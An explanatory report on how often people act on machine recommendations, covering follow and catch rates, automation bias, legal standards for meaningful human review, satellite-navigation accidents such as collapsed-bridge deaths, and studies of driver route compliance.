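# How often people carry out machine recommendations: satellite navigation, clinical decision support and aircraft automation

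## Machines that advise, people who act, and what to measure

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, so it affects the world through the people who use its answers. Some writers regard this as a safeguard, and others reply that an oracle is in effect an agent if people follow its answers. The dispute depends partly on how often people act on a machine's output without a check that could have stopped them if the output was wrong.

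Drivers, clinicians and pilots have worked for decades with recommendations from satellite navigation, clinical decision support and cockpit automation. The evidence on how they use these systems includes accident reports, logs of everyday use and many experiments. Interpreting it requires some care with terms, because a person who follows a machine nearly all the time may be a good check on it or a useless one.

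### Who acts in each setting

To enact a machine's output is to carry it out. A satellite navigation device works out a route from its position and a stored map and announces each turn, and the driver enacts the advice by steering. The driver can see the road and the signs and is free to ignore the device, but often has only a few seconds to decide before the junction.

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, reminders or recommendations about a particular patient. A drug interaction warning or a suggested diagnosis affects treatment only when a clinician places, alters or cancels an order. The clinician may have examined the patient and may know things that are not in the record. A pharmacist or nurse may also check the order before the patient gets the drug, so a study limited to the prescriber's screen will miss some of the checks.

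An aircraft's autopilot moves the control surfaces itself. The pilots choose a heading or an altitude, or load a route into the flight management system (the cockpit computer that stores the route and sends steering commands to the autopilot), then watch the instruments. A pilot therefore has to intervene to stop a wrong command, and can't just ignore it as a driver can ignore a wrong instruction to turn. Some cockpit systems, however, only give instructions. When two aircraft come too close, a collision-avoidance system issues a resolution advisory (an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed), and on most airliners the pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand.

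### Following and catching

The follow rate is the share of all machine outputs that people act on, right and wrong outputs together. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that people notice and do not act on. Let p be the share of outputs that are right, a the follow rate when the output is right, and b the follow rate when it is wrong. The overall follow rate F is then

F = a·p + b·(1 − p)

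and the catch rate is 1 − b. Suppose a machine gives 100 outputs, of which 98 are right:

| Person | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | Follow rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 98 of 98 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Catches one error | 98 of 98 | 1 of 2 | 99% | 50% |
| Rejects one right output | 97 of 98 | 2 of 2 | 99% | 0% |

A person who catches one of the two errors follows the machine's recommendations at a rate one percentage point lower than someone who follows everything, and at the same rate as someone who rejects one good output and misses both errors. When the machine is reliable, p is so close to 1 that the term containing b adds almost nothing to the sum.

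Catches cannot outnumber overrides, so the catch rate can be at most (1 − F)/(1 − p), which is 50% when people follow 99% of outputs and 2% of outputs are wrong. If F is higher than p, people must have acted on some errors. If F equals p, we can't infer anything about the catch rate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which a machine is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. All their decisions could be right, if they override only the errors, or just a third could be, if they override only good advice.

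Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites this figure. The paper grants that the figure may reflect trust in the tool, but asks how much independent judgment remains. Answering that would also require knowing how often VioGén was wrong and what the officers did in those cases.

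A person overrides an output by dismissing it or acting against it, whether or not they have thought about it. A clinician who closes nine alerts in ten without reading them will also close about nine in ten of the wrong ones. The share of wrong outputs overridden, 1 − b, is then about 90%, although the clinician has not noticed any errors. Comparing a with b reveals this, because they are equal when a person overrides blindly and a is well above b when the person can tell good outputs from bad.

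*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 people that yields all of these quantities. Participants, who had some experience of buying used cars, judged whether the asking price in a listing was reasonable and were shown an AI system's verdict. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them. Participants followed the AI on 69.5% of trials and overrode it on 30.5%, made up of 20.8 percentage points where the AI was right and 9.7 where it was wrong. They therefore followed right advice about 72% of the time (a) and wrong advice about 61% of the time (b), which gives a catch rate of about 39%. Overriding 30.5% of outputs at random would have caught 30.5% of the errors, so examining the photographs and mileages raised the catch rate by only about eight points. Participants decided correctly on about 64% of trials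 and would have reached 75% by accepting every verdict.

The same experiment shows why a better overall result is poor evidence of better checking. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. They followed right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but caught wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Their overall accuracy was slightly higher because right advice was three times as common as wrong, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. The participants were lay people paid a small fixed fee and using an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a cardiologist or an airline captain would behave. In those jobs too, however, accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors if the advice is usually right.

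The same conditions can help people both follow good advice and catch bad advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering questions from an American law-school admission test did best at both when a language model explained the AI's answer. The only safe course is to report the two rates separately. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks institutions for something similar, naming error detection rate and override frequency as separate measures of oversight.

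### Automation bias and meaningful intervention

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into omission and commission. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a prescriber overlooks a dangerous dose because no alert appeared. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output although other available information contradicts it, as when a driver turns past a no-entry sign because the device announced the turn. Experimenters have produced both in simulated cockpits. The formula as it stands includes only commission errors, through b. It includes omission errors only if the machine's silence is counted as an output meaning that all is well.

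A meaningful intervention is a check by a person who has independent information, time and authority, and who would depart from the output if it were wrong. Regulators draw a similar line under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions made solely by automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. They require more than token human involvement, because otherwise a firm could escape the restriction by paying an employee to click "approve".

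Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU and has since written the words "meaningful human involvement" into its own version. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, gives five criteria. The person should

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
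- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A person must review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody samples have no human involvement.

The regulator has applied the test to recruitment software that scores job applicants. Most of the employers it dealt with thought they were using the scores as decision support. In one case in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager trained to review every score looks mainly at the applicants the software has marked green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to make each one. A single follow rate for this manager would mix reviewed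 decisions about green applicants with unreviewed rejections of red ones.

People who are formally allowed to overrule a machine may also have little real freedom to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support, and advisers could change its classification. But the advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS considers a decision effectively automated when the person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it.

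These rules cover decisions about people, not a driver's choice of turning, but their conditions apply well enough to drivers and pilots. We can ask what they could see, how long they had and whether they were free to refuse. The legal criteria cannot establish the last part of the definition, that the person would depart from a wrong output. A trained reviewer with ample time and full authority may still approve every error. Testing this requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and the surest way to know is to plant errors. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons and other threats into the X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments. Because the system's operator knows how many threats were inserted, the share that screeners find is a true catch rate, at least for the kinds of threats planted.

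### Agreement and influence

A follow rate measures how often people's actions match a machine's output, whether or not the output caused them. A commuter whose usual road home is the route the device recommends matches it every evening, but would drive the same way with the device switched off. This matters for the argument about oracles because an answer has an effect through people's actions only if it changes what they do.

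To separate agreement from influence, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided alone. The usual method is to record a first judgment, show the machine's output, and then record the final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the first judgment already matches the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore leaves those cases out and reports a switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Suppose one doctor already agrees with 90 of 100 recommendations and switches on 6 of the other 10, while a colleague already agrees with 60 and switches on 36 of the other 40. Both have a follow rate of 96%, but their switch rates are 60% and 90%, and the machine changed 6 of the first doctor's decisions and 36 of the second's.

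Participants in the used-car experiment saw the listing and the AI's verdict together, so the experiment did not record a first judgment. Its follow rate of 69.5% mixes people whom the AI persuaded with people who would have reached the same view without it. When there are only two possible answers, this mixing is considerable, because even someone tossing a coin would "follow" the AI half the time.

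Recording a first judgment makes people think before they see the machine's output, which is why the EDPS recommends that auditors consider the practice as a way to reduce automation bias. Rates from such experiments may therefore understate how far people rely on a machine in ordinary work. The method also assumes that people have a first judgment to record. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes a person who can form a prediction about each case. A driver in a strange city at night often cannot, so nearly all of that driver's following is due to the machine's influence. Comparing people who have the machine with similar people who do not avoids both problems, but it gives an average effect and cannot show which individual decisions the machine changed.

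Whether a device influences a driver's decision is separate from whether the driver checks its output. If a driver already believes, wrongly, that a bridge is open and the device routes the car across it, the device has not changed the decision, but the driver has still missed an error, which counts against the catch rate.

### Why collections of accidents give no rate

Much of the best-known evidence about people and automation comes from accidents. Kahn and colleagues report that the American road-safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that steers while the driver is supposed to supervise. In its initial investigations, the regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. Neither number comes with a count of the journeys on which drivers used Autopilot, so neither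 gives a crash rate.

Counting the journeys would still not give a catch rate. A driver who sees that the announced road ends in a river, and brakes, files no report. Nor does one who follows a wrong instruction into a dead end and turns round. If N is the number of outputs and h the share of enacted errors that end in a recorded accident, the expected number of accidents is

N · (1 − p) · b · h

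If a navigation system gives a million instructions and 2% are wrong, drivers receive 20,000 wrong instructions. Ten accidents could happen because drivers follow all 20,000 and one in 2,000 causes an accident. Ten could also happen because drivers catch 90% of the errors and follow the other 2,000, of which one in 200 causes an accident. Accident records and newspaper coverage would look the same in both cases.

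An accident report can establish that a particular person carried on even though contrary evidence was in plain view. Investigators often reconstruct what that person saw, heard and assumed in far more detail than any log of ordinary use contains.

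## Drivers led into hazards by satellite navigation

Incidents in which drivers follow a navigation device into danger are common enough to have a nickname, "death by GPS", but no official body counts them. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues made the first systematic study, *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (2017). They asked police departments in Minneapolis and Aachen and two American federal safety agencies, among others, but none had a dataset. They collected news reports instead, a method they took from public health, where researchers have used newspapers to study rare events that police records do not separate out, such as collisions between cars and wheelchairs.

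### The 158 incidents

Lin and colleagues searched LexisNexis, a database of news articles, for English-language stories published from 2010 on, which excluded the earliest generation of devices. They refined their search terms over several rounds until about 41% of the stories returned were relevant. This gave them 408 articles. Two researchers read these, removed opinion columns that described no particular event, and kept only the more detailed report when two covered the same event. That left 158 articles, each about a different incident.

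Two members of the team, trained in both geography and computer science, then coded the articles for what happened, how serious it was, what had gone wrong technically and several other features. They first coded the same 40 articles separately to check their agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 across the features. Each then coded part of the remainder alone, leaving a feature blank when an article gave too little information.

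| What happened | Incidents | Share of all 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash involving a single vehicle | 51 | 32% |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 | 17% |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 | 8% |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 | 20% |
| Long detour | 25 | 16% |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 | 4% |
| Trespass | 5 | 3% |

Crashes of all kinds made up 57% of the incidents. The articles describe 52 deaths, including those of two children. Lin and colleagues report 45 fatal incidents in their text but 44 in their table. The lower figure is probably right, because it makes the four grades of seriousness add up to the total of 158 incidents. Another 23 incidents caused serious injury. The rest, more than half, led to lost money, lost time or trouble with the law. For example, a group of skiers bound for La Plagne in the Alps arrived in a town called Plagne, 715 km away.

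Single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of the crashes in the collection, compared with 15% in a representative sample of crashes reported to American police. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and low bridges made up 42%, compared with less than 2% in the police sample. Lin and colleagues infer that crashes involving navigation devices differ in kind from ordinary ones, but caution that the two datasets are not directly comparable. Part of the gap may also come from how these crashes reach the news. When a lorry gets stuck under a bridge, people ask how it got there and the driver mentions the device, but a driver who hits the car in front while following a good route has little reason to mention it.

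Newspapers also favour fatal and unusual events, so the share of incidents that were fatal (28%) may be too high. Lin and colleagues point out that the collection also misses deaths where the driver was alone and nothing at the scene revealed what the device displayed, which would make the share too low. Nobody knows what fraction of all such incidents the 158 in the collection represent, and 97% of the articles came from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. As with any collection of accidents, neither an accident rate nor a catch rate can be calculated from these incidents.

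Of the incidents where the coders could tell where the people involved were from, 78% involved people from outside the area. The coders could not tell for 37% of all incidents, so the articles establish that about half of all incidents involved people from outside the area. People probably use navigation more when they are away from home, so these figures do not show that a stranger is more likely than a local to follow a given wrong instruction.

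The coders named a technical cause in about 120 of the incidents. In 64 of these (53%), the map had missing or wrong attributes, meaning facts about a road other than its position. Thirty of the 64 concerned physical characteristics such as width or surface, and 17 concerned the clearance under a bridge. Smaller groups involved traffic rules, ferry lines that the map treated as roads, and temporary blockages. Unclear instructions or displays accounted for 18 incidents, unsuitable route preferences for another 18, and wrong destinations for 15. Only five involved a road or other object that was missing from the map or in the wrong place.

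Drivers can sometimes see a hazard that is missing from the map. When a device routes a tall lorry under a low bridge because the map lacks the clearance height, the driver can still see the bridge. The 53% figure therefore includes drivers who ignored a visible hazard as well as drivers who had no warning. How far an incident shows uncritical following depends on whether the driver could see the hazard. Lin and colleagues do not list visibility among the main features, so it can only be determined from the details of individual incidents.

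### Hazards in plain view

One of the 158 articles describes a man driving at night towards a motorway. The slip road ran immediately beside a railway line, so an instruction to turn right could refer to either. When his device gave that instruction, he turned onto the tracks. Ten kilometres later a train destroyed the car, and he survived by jumping out.

The instruction was correct but incomplete. Lin and colleagues classify the fault as guidance too simple for a complicated junction, and an attentive driver with a few seconds to choose in the dark might have made the same turn. It is harder to excuse the man for continuing along the railway line for ten kilometres, when he had time to check and could have stopped. At 60 km/h the distance would have taken ten minutes, and the rails in the headlights and the jolting of the wheels would have been evidence of the mistake all the way.

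The screen may have reassured some drivers in this position. In three other incidents, people drove along railway tracks that ran parallel to a road, and Lin and colleagues suspect that a technique called map matching contributed. Because satellite positions are slightly inaccurate, the software displays the car on the nearest road, even if the car is actually on a railway line a few metres away. A driver who doubts the turn and checks the screen then sees what looks like confirmation. Map matching may also have contributed to some of the cases of driving on the wrong side of divided roads. In one of those cases, a driver entered a motorway by the wrong ramp and continued for 48 km.

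Other drivers kept following the device despite a great deal of contrary evidence. A woman in Belgium set out for a nearby railway station and ended up in Croatia, after passing road signs in several languages. Another woman, who drove into a swamp, explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay." Her account closely fits the definition of automation bias, since she relied on the device's route instead of judging the ground ahead. But she gave it after the accident, when drivers have a motive to blame the device. Most of what the articles report about drivers' states of mind has the same weakness.

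A correct instruction can also contribute to an error. At an unusual junction, one driver's screen showed that she should go straight on, but not who had priority. She ignored a visible sign telling her to give way and hit a cyclist. If she took the lack of a warning on the screen to mean that the way was clear, she made an omission error.

### Roads that got worse by degrees

In 2011 a Canadian couple travelling through rural Nevada chose the "shortest path" option on their navigation device. The route included a little-maintained road. They got lost and were stranded for 49 days, during which the husband died.

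They could first have checked the route when they picked it, but the option described only its length, and according to Lin and colleagues they chose it without understanding the consequences. On the road, they had more chances to compare the ground they were driving on with what they had expected. Borchers, in *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"*, adds that they were driving at night, which would have made this harder. That detail is uncertain because the article misreports the study elsewhere, giving its count of 44 fatal incidents as the number of people seriously injured.

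The case falls between visible and invisible hazards. The couple could see the condition of the road as far as the headlights reached, but not how far it went on or how long they would have to wait for help. A deteriorating road also gets only a little worse with each kilometre, so drivers may never reach a point where they have to decide whether to turn back.

A British family in Australia spent four days stranded on an unsealed road that torrential rain had turned to mud. They had followed their satellite navigation device because they thought its route was a significant shortcut. People expect a shortcut to look like a minor road, so drivers who think the device has found one they would have missed can take a rough track as a sign that it is working. Both stories show people relying on a route over what they could see, but less plainly than the case involving ten kilometres of railway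 line.

### Hazards the driver could not see

Philip Paxson died on 30 September 2022 on his way home from his daughter's ninth birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina. Fortune (2023) reported that he was driving through an unfamiliar neighbourhood when Google Maps allegedly directed him over a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family say he had never been to the house where the party was held, that he looked up the route before leaving, and that the app showed the bridge as passable. It was about 11 p.m. and raining, and the road was unlit. His Jeep went off the edge and fell about six metres into Snow Creek, where he drowned. The bridge had no markings or barricades, according to McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), a commentary for teachers of business law.

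Nothing along the road contradicted the map until the headlights reached the place where the road stopped, and by then Paxson may have been too close to brake. People who lived nearby knew about the bridge, but he did not. Driving too fast on a wet night to stop within the range of the headlights is arguably a mistake, but it would not show deference to a machine, because a driver with a paper map or no map could make the same mistake.

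Two years later, three men died in similar circumstances in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. They were travelling from Noida to a wedding near Bareilly on 24 November 2024 when their car went off an incomplete bridge into the Ramganga river. Rediff (2024) quotes a police officer as saying that floods earlier in the year had brought down the front part of the bridge, that the map did not show the change, and that the approach had no safety barriers or warning signs. The BBC's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps* notes that local people knew about the damage and avoided the bridge, but the three men came from elsewhere.

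The reports disagree about when the accident happened, which affects how to read the case. Rediff puts it in the early hours of Sunday, while The Tribune's *Misled by GPS, car falls into river in UP's Bareilly; 3 dead*, which carried the first police account, puts it at about ten in the morning. Before dawn, the driver would have been in much the same position as Paxson. In daylight at ten, he might have been able to see the missing section from some distance, depending on the weather and the shape of the approach. The police said he did not realise the bridge was unsafe, which fits either time. The case therefore belongs only provisionally with the invisible hazards.

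A more recent accident in the same state may be similar. In late October 2026 a car following a Google Maps route fell into the Ganges at Unnao, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026). One young man swam to safety, and the driver was still missing 22 hours later. Jagran files the story under road erosion. If the river had cut away part of the road, the driver may have had as little warning as Paxson did, but the account is early and comes from one newspaper.

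*Navigasyon yanlış yolu gösterdi, dereye uçtu*, a June report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, describes another 2026 accident, in which a driver in Bursa lost control of the car and went into a stream, allegedly because the navigation device showed the wrong way. Speed or a misjudged bend can cause a driver to lose control on any route. Without evidence of what the device displayed, the accident cannot count as a case of a driver following its directions.

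The drivers in the bridge cases acted on wrong directions, so each case counts as a miss when calculating catch rates. But drivers need independent information to intervene meaningfully, and the driver at Snow Creek appears to have had none until it was too late. Even a very careful driver with the same map on the same dark road might have done the same.

### Distracted drivers

Lin and colleagues found that distraction by the device was associated with more serious outcomes and contributed to 21 of the fatal incidents. In five of those, people were using functions they did not need for navigation. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map, and another killed a pedestrian while adjusting the device in an area she did not know. In a non-fatal incident, a driver injured a cyclist while searching the device for somewhere to eat.

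These three people had accidents because they were looking at a screen instead of the road, not because they obeyed an instruction. A phone or a radio could have distracted them in the same way, and the route on the display could have been correct. Their accidents are therefore not evidence about the follow rate or the catch rate. Distraction figured in close to half of the fatal incidents, so the 52 deaths are a poor measure of what happens when people trust wrong directions, although the nickname "death by GPS" suggests otherwise.

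### Who is to blame

Public comment on these incidents often begins by questioning the driver. Witnesses ask why someone did not question a puddle that never seemed to end, or did not notice that the road signs had changed language. Providers' terms of service also place responsibility on the driver. Ashish Nair, a former Google Maps employee who founded another mapping company, told the BBC that navigation apps cannot be responsible for accidents because their terms require users to apply their own judgment and warn that actual conditions may differ. In Outlook Business' *Google Maps' Wrong Direction in UP Accident Triggers Accountability Debate*, an Indian lawyer described the app as an assistant, not a definitive guide, and thought it would be hard to hold Google liable when users had accepted the terms. After two doctors drove into a river in Kerala in 2023, police warned people against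 relying too much on the app when roads were flooded.

This argument is strong in the case of the man on the railway line but much weaker for the collapsed bridges. Drivers can judge only what they can see, and they cannot learn that a bridge has collapsed from a general instruction to pay attention.

Those who blame the provider argue that it knew or could have known about the hazard. Paxson's family sued Google in September 2023. Hannah Schoenbaum of the Associated Press reported, from emails the family filed with the court, that a Hickory resident had used the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to report that it was sending drivers over the collapsed bridge. Google confirmed in November 2020 that it had received her report and was reviewing the change. The family allege that Google did nothing further and that the app still showed the bridge as passable in April 2023, six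 months after Paxson's death. They also argue that Google could have inferred the closure from its traffic data, since no car had crossed for nine years.

Nair's description of how Google updates its maps helps explain such a failure, whether or not it is excusable. Google learns of closures from changes in how users' phones move and from reports by governments and the public. It receives millions of complaints a day, more than its staff can handle, so it gives priority to those about busy roads and those from authorities. A broken bridge on a minor road gets low priority because hardly anyone drives there and, if the authorities have neglected it, they are unlikely to have reported it.

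Google told the Associated Press that its goal was to provide accurate routes and that it was reviewing the suit. As of October 2023 the case had neither settled nor gone to trial, so the account of Google's conduct was still the family's allegation. According to McGraw Hill, a jury would have to decide whether Google owed Paxson a duty of care and whether it breached that duty by failing to redirect or warn him. North Carolina recognises contributory negligence, a defence under which a claimant's own carelessness can defeat the claim. If Google used this defence, the court would have to consider whether Paxson should have noticed the missing bridge. The same question determines whether he followed the directions uncritically or was unlucky.

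Indian lawyers disagree about whether a navigation provider is liable for such accidents. One told the BBC that the Information Technology Act protects a platform that only passes on other people's information, but that a provider might still be liable if it had received correct information in time and failed to act. If the Hickory accident had happened in India, the resident's warning two years earlier would have been the central evidence.

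Those responsible for the road may also be at fault. A barrier across the approach would have stopped Paxson whatever his phone displayed, and his family are also suing two businesses and an individual who they say owned or controlled the bridge. After the deaths near Bareilly, police opened a case against four engineers from the state's public works department. *Google Maps removes route over damaged bridge after causing three deaths* (Pandey, 2024) reports that district officials blamed the department for failing to put up proper signs. One official said the department had built a small wall across the road but people had broken it. If so, the department had recognised the danger but had not made sure the road stayed blocked.

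Rediff reported that the Bareilly inquiry also covered a regional Google officer whom police had not yet named in the case. The BBC said the complaint, on charges of culpable homicide, included an unnamed Google Maps official. Police later questioned a Google official, and Google removed the road from its map within days. No trial or final finding has been reported in the two years since, and the bridge has still not been repaired. In October 2026, Jagran's *3 मौतों के बाद भी 5 बार अटकी फाइल!* (2026) reported that a finance committee's objections had held up a 1.4 billion rupee proposal and that the divisional commissioner had written to the state government to ask for the money.

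Lin and colleagues think it is wrong to blame only the users, and they direct their recommendations at designers. Some of these would reduce wrong outputs. Map companies could leave new roads off their maps until they have data on surface and clearance, and routing software could consider the vehicle and the weather, so that it did not send an ordinary car down a dirt road after heavy rain. Other recommendations would help drivers catch the errors that remain. If a car's measured position stayed slightly off the road for some time, the device could ask the driver to look outside and confirm that the road was a legal one. That prompt might have helped the people who drove along railway tracks, because they could have seen the tracks, but it would not have helped Paxson, whose car was exactly where the map showed a road.

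Maps can show hazards of that kind only if people who know about the damage report it. Nair told the BBC that authorities in Singapore log road changes for apps to use, but that India has no such system. Google has since begun to introduce alerts in India about disruptions and about accident-prone areas, using data from city authorities for the accident-prone areas. The disruption alerts started on highways and major roads in New Delhi, Mumbai and Bangalore, which leaves out country roads like the one to the Ramganga bridge.

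## How often drivers follow ordinary route advice

Traffic planners hope to relieve congestion by using navigation apps to spread drivers over more roads, which works only if drivers take the advice. Researchers have therefore compared recommended routes with the routes drivers took. In most of their results, drivers followed the recommended route between half and three-quarters of the time. This rate depends heavily on what counts as following, and the researchers did not record which recommendations were wrong, so their figures don't show how often drivers caught the errors.

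### Logs and recordings of real trips

*The Analysis of drivers' compliance rate in car navigation systems* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2010) examined about 26,000 route requests to SK Tmap, a South Korean navigation service that uses live traffic data. Drivers in and around Seoul made the requests on a Wednesday and a Sunday in December 2009. The compliance rate was 68% in the weekday peak, 73% at other times on the weekday and 69% on the Sunday. The paper does not define the rate precisely, so it is unclear whether a driver who left the route once and then rejoined it counts as compliant.

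The same paper gives a "route deviation rate" of 6–22% on weekdays and 5–13% at weekends. These figures come from dividing the distance driven by the distance suggested, so they are not the share of trips that left the route. On the weekday this ratio averaged 1.08 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the range of 0.94 to 1.22 is the average plus or minus one standard deviation. The 6% therefore refers to drivers who went 6% less far than the device suggested. A driver who took a completely different road of the same length would score 1.00, the same as one who followed every instruction.

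*Exploratory Analysis of Traveller's Compliance with Smartphone Personal Route Advice* (Djukic, Wilmink and colleagues, 2016) used data from Superroute, an app that gave drivers in Amsterdam personal route advice in real time. Around half of the travellers who received advice were willing to comply with it in various situations, though travellers often kept to their preferred routes and habits. This is a share of travellers, so it does not show how often any one of them followed the app. The trial also used load balancing, so the advice took account of other people's travel times as well as the driver's own (Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues, *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial*). This may have given drivers less reason to follow it.

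*Modeling Drivers' Route Choices and Route Compliance*, a University of Michigan study by Yu, Bao and colleagues, has a clearer definition of compliance. The researchers lent 43 people a phone with a navigation app for two weeks and paid them $100 each. Before a trip, the app offered up to three routes, labelled with their distance, time and fuel use. The driver chose one and then received spoken directions. The researchers told participants that one of the routes was probably the best for them but that they did not have to follow it. For 737 trips by 39 drivers, they compared the chosen route with the phone's record of where the car went. On average, a driver followed the whole chosen route on 56.7% of trips.

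These drivers had chosen the route themselves just before setting off, so many of their departures from it must have been changes of mind. People also change their minds about routes they plan without an app. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research by Papinski and others in which 20% of participants departed from their planned routes.

Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, recorded fewer trips but in much more detail. They filmed 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan, with a dashboard camera, recorded their phone screens, and later interviewed them about clips of the moments when they left the route. Drivers set out on a recommended route on 37 of 65 trips and on a usual route on the other 28, in some cases with the app still running. Only 12 trips had no departure from the app's first recommendation, and the 65 trips had 153 departures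 in total.

Samson and Sumi's drivers made no departures on 18% of trips, against 57% in Michigan, but the two teams counted departures differently. Samson and Sumi included cases where a driver went looking for another parking space because the first was full. Yu and colleagues ignored small departures in car parks, shopping centres and housing developments at either end of a trip. Another 25 of Samson and Sumi's trips had only one departure, near the beginning or end. Ignoring those departures would raise their share from 18% to 57%. The close match with Michigan is partly luck, but the recalculation shows how much a rule about parking can change the result.

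### Counting trips and counting turns

Yu and colleagues scored a trip as "not followed" if the driver departed from the route even once on a public road. A driver who obeyed 19 of 20 instructions and ignored one to take a street she preferred would have followed 95% of the instructions, but her trip would still count as "not followed".

Suppose now that drivers make 100 trips and complete 57 of them exactly as recommended, roughly as in Michigan. The share of instructions they obeyed depends on how many instructions each trip had and how many they ignored on the other 43:

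| Instructions per trip | Obeyed, if each failed trip had one departure | Obeyed, if each failed trip had three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 87% |
| 20 | 98% | 94% |
| 40 | 99% | 97% |

In Samson and Sumi's recordings, drivers who departed from the suggested route did so about three times per trip on average. Drivers could therefore follow the whole route on only 57% of trips and still follow well over 90% of individual turn instructions.

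Drivers also look less compliant on longer trips when researchers count whole trips rather than single instructions. If a driver follows each instruction with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of completing a trip of n instructions without a departure is qⁿ. With q at 98%, that is 82% for 10 instructions, 67% for 20 and 45% for 40. This may help explain why drivers in Seoul complied more on trips under 10 km (75–79%) than on longer ones (65–70%), although people usually know the roads better on short trips. Lee and colleagues found this surprising and attribute it to the bridges over the Han River and the access points to main roads. Longer trips also have more junctions where a driver can leave the route, but that can't be the whole explanation, because compliance did not fall any further on trips over 30 km.

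Traffic planners can sensibly measure compliance over a whole route. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025), a typical example, describes a model trained to predict compliance from past trips, each labelled 1 if the driver followed the recommended path and 0 if not. For safety, the single instruction matters more, because one wrong turn can put a car on a railway line. Drivers who abandon 43% of their routes may not refuse dangerous turns at the same rate.

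Counting turns can overstate how often drivers follow advice, because the device calculates a new route from the car's current position when a driver leaves the original one. A commuter who ignores the device and drives home the usual way may be counted as following its advice again a junction or two later, once the new route matches the usual one.

### What drivers say they do

People report following their apps more often than the recordings show. The University of Florida's *How Do Drivers Change Their Routes When Using Navigation Apps?* summarises an Atlanta study based on 237 interviews. Among app users, 46% said they followed the suggested route on 80–99% of trips, and 25% said they always did. By these answers, users would average between 62%, if the remaining 29% never follow the app, and about 94%, if they follow it on just under 80% of trips. The researchers also collected location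 histories, but from only 27 people, too few to check the answers properly.

Part of the gap probably comes from the difference between counting trips and counting turns, since someone who takes one shortcut on the way to work may well say they followed the route. People also misjudge what they would do. In *Assessing the Impacts of Real-Time GPS Navigation Applications on Trip Routing* (2024), surveyed commuters in Broward County, Florida, said they were likely to divert 20–39% of the time, but the actual diversion rate was 1–20%.

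*Achieving social routing via navigation apps* (Vosough and Roncoli, 2024) reviews similar evidence on requests to take a slower route for the benefit of other drivers. In one survey experiment, 80% said they would comply when the detour added 10% to the fastest travel time, and this share fell almost linearly as the detour grew. In American field data, 42% complied with advice to switch routes when the difference in travel time was small and 39% when it was large. The two studies also differed in ways other than method, so the gap between 80% and about 40% is only a rough guide to how much people overstate their willingness to comply.

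### Matching a route without following advice

Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding individual routing behaviour*, used 92,419 location tracks from 526 private cars in a European country over 18 months. They identified each driver's favourite route between places the driver visited repeatedly, then looked up the same journeys on a popular online routing service. About 53% of the favourite routes differed from the service's first choice. For about 34% of the routine journeys, none of the driver's routes matched any of the service's suggestions (up to three). These figures are easily mistaken for compliance rates, but they compare drivers' routes with suggestions the researchers looked up afterwards.

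Lima and colleagues compared the drivers' favourite routes with the navigation service's advice afterwards, and the devices in the cars only recorded positions. Nobody knows which drivers, if any, had seen that advice, so even the 47% of favourites that matched the service's first choice are not evidence that drivers followed it. The researchers' popular article in The Conversation, *Recalculating by not driving the optimal route you're causing traffic jams*, described the favourites as differing from "the optimal routes suggested by navigation devices", which sounds as if the drivers had received suggestions and rejected them. People also have least need of advice on routine journeys. In the Atlanta interviews, 78% used apps for first-time trips but only 46% for regular commutes.

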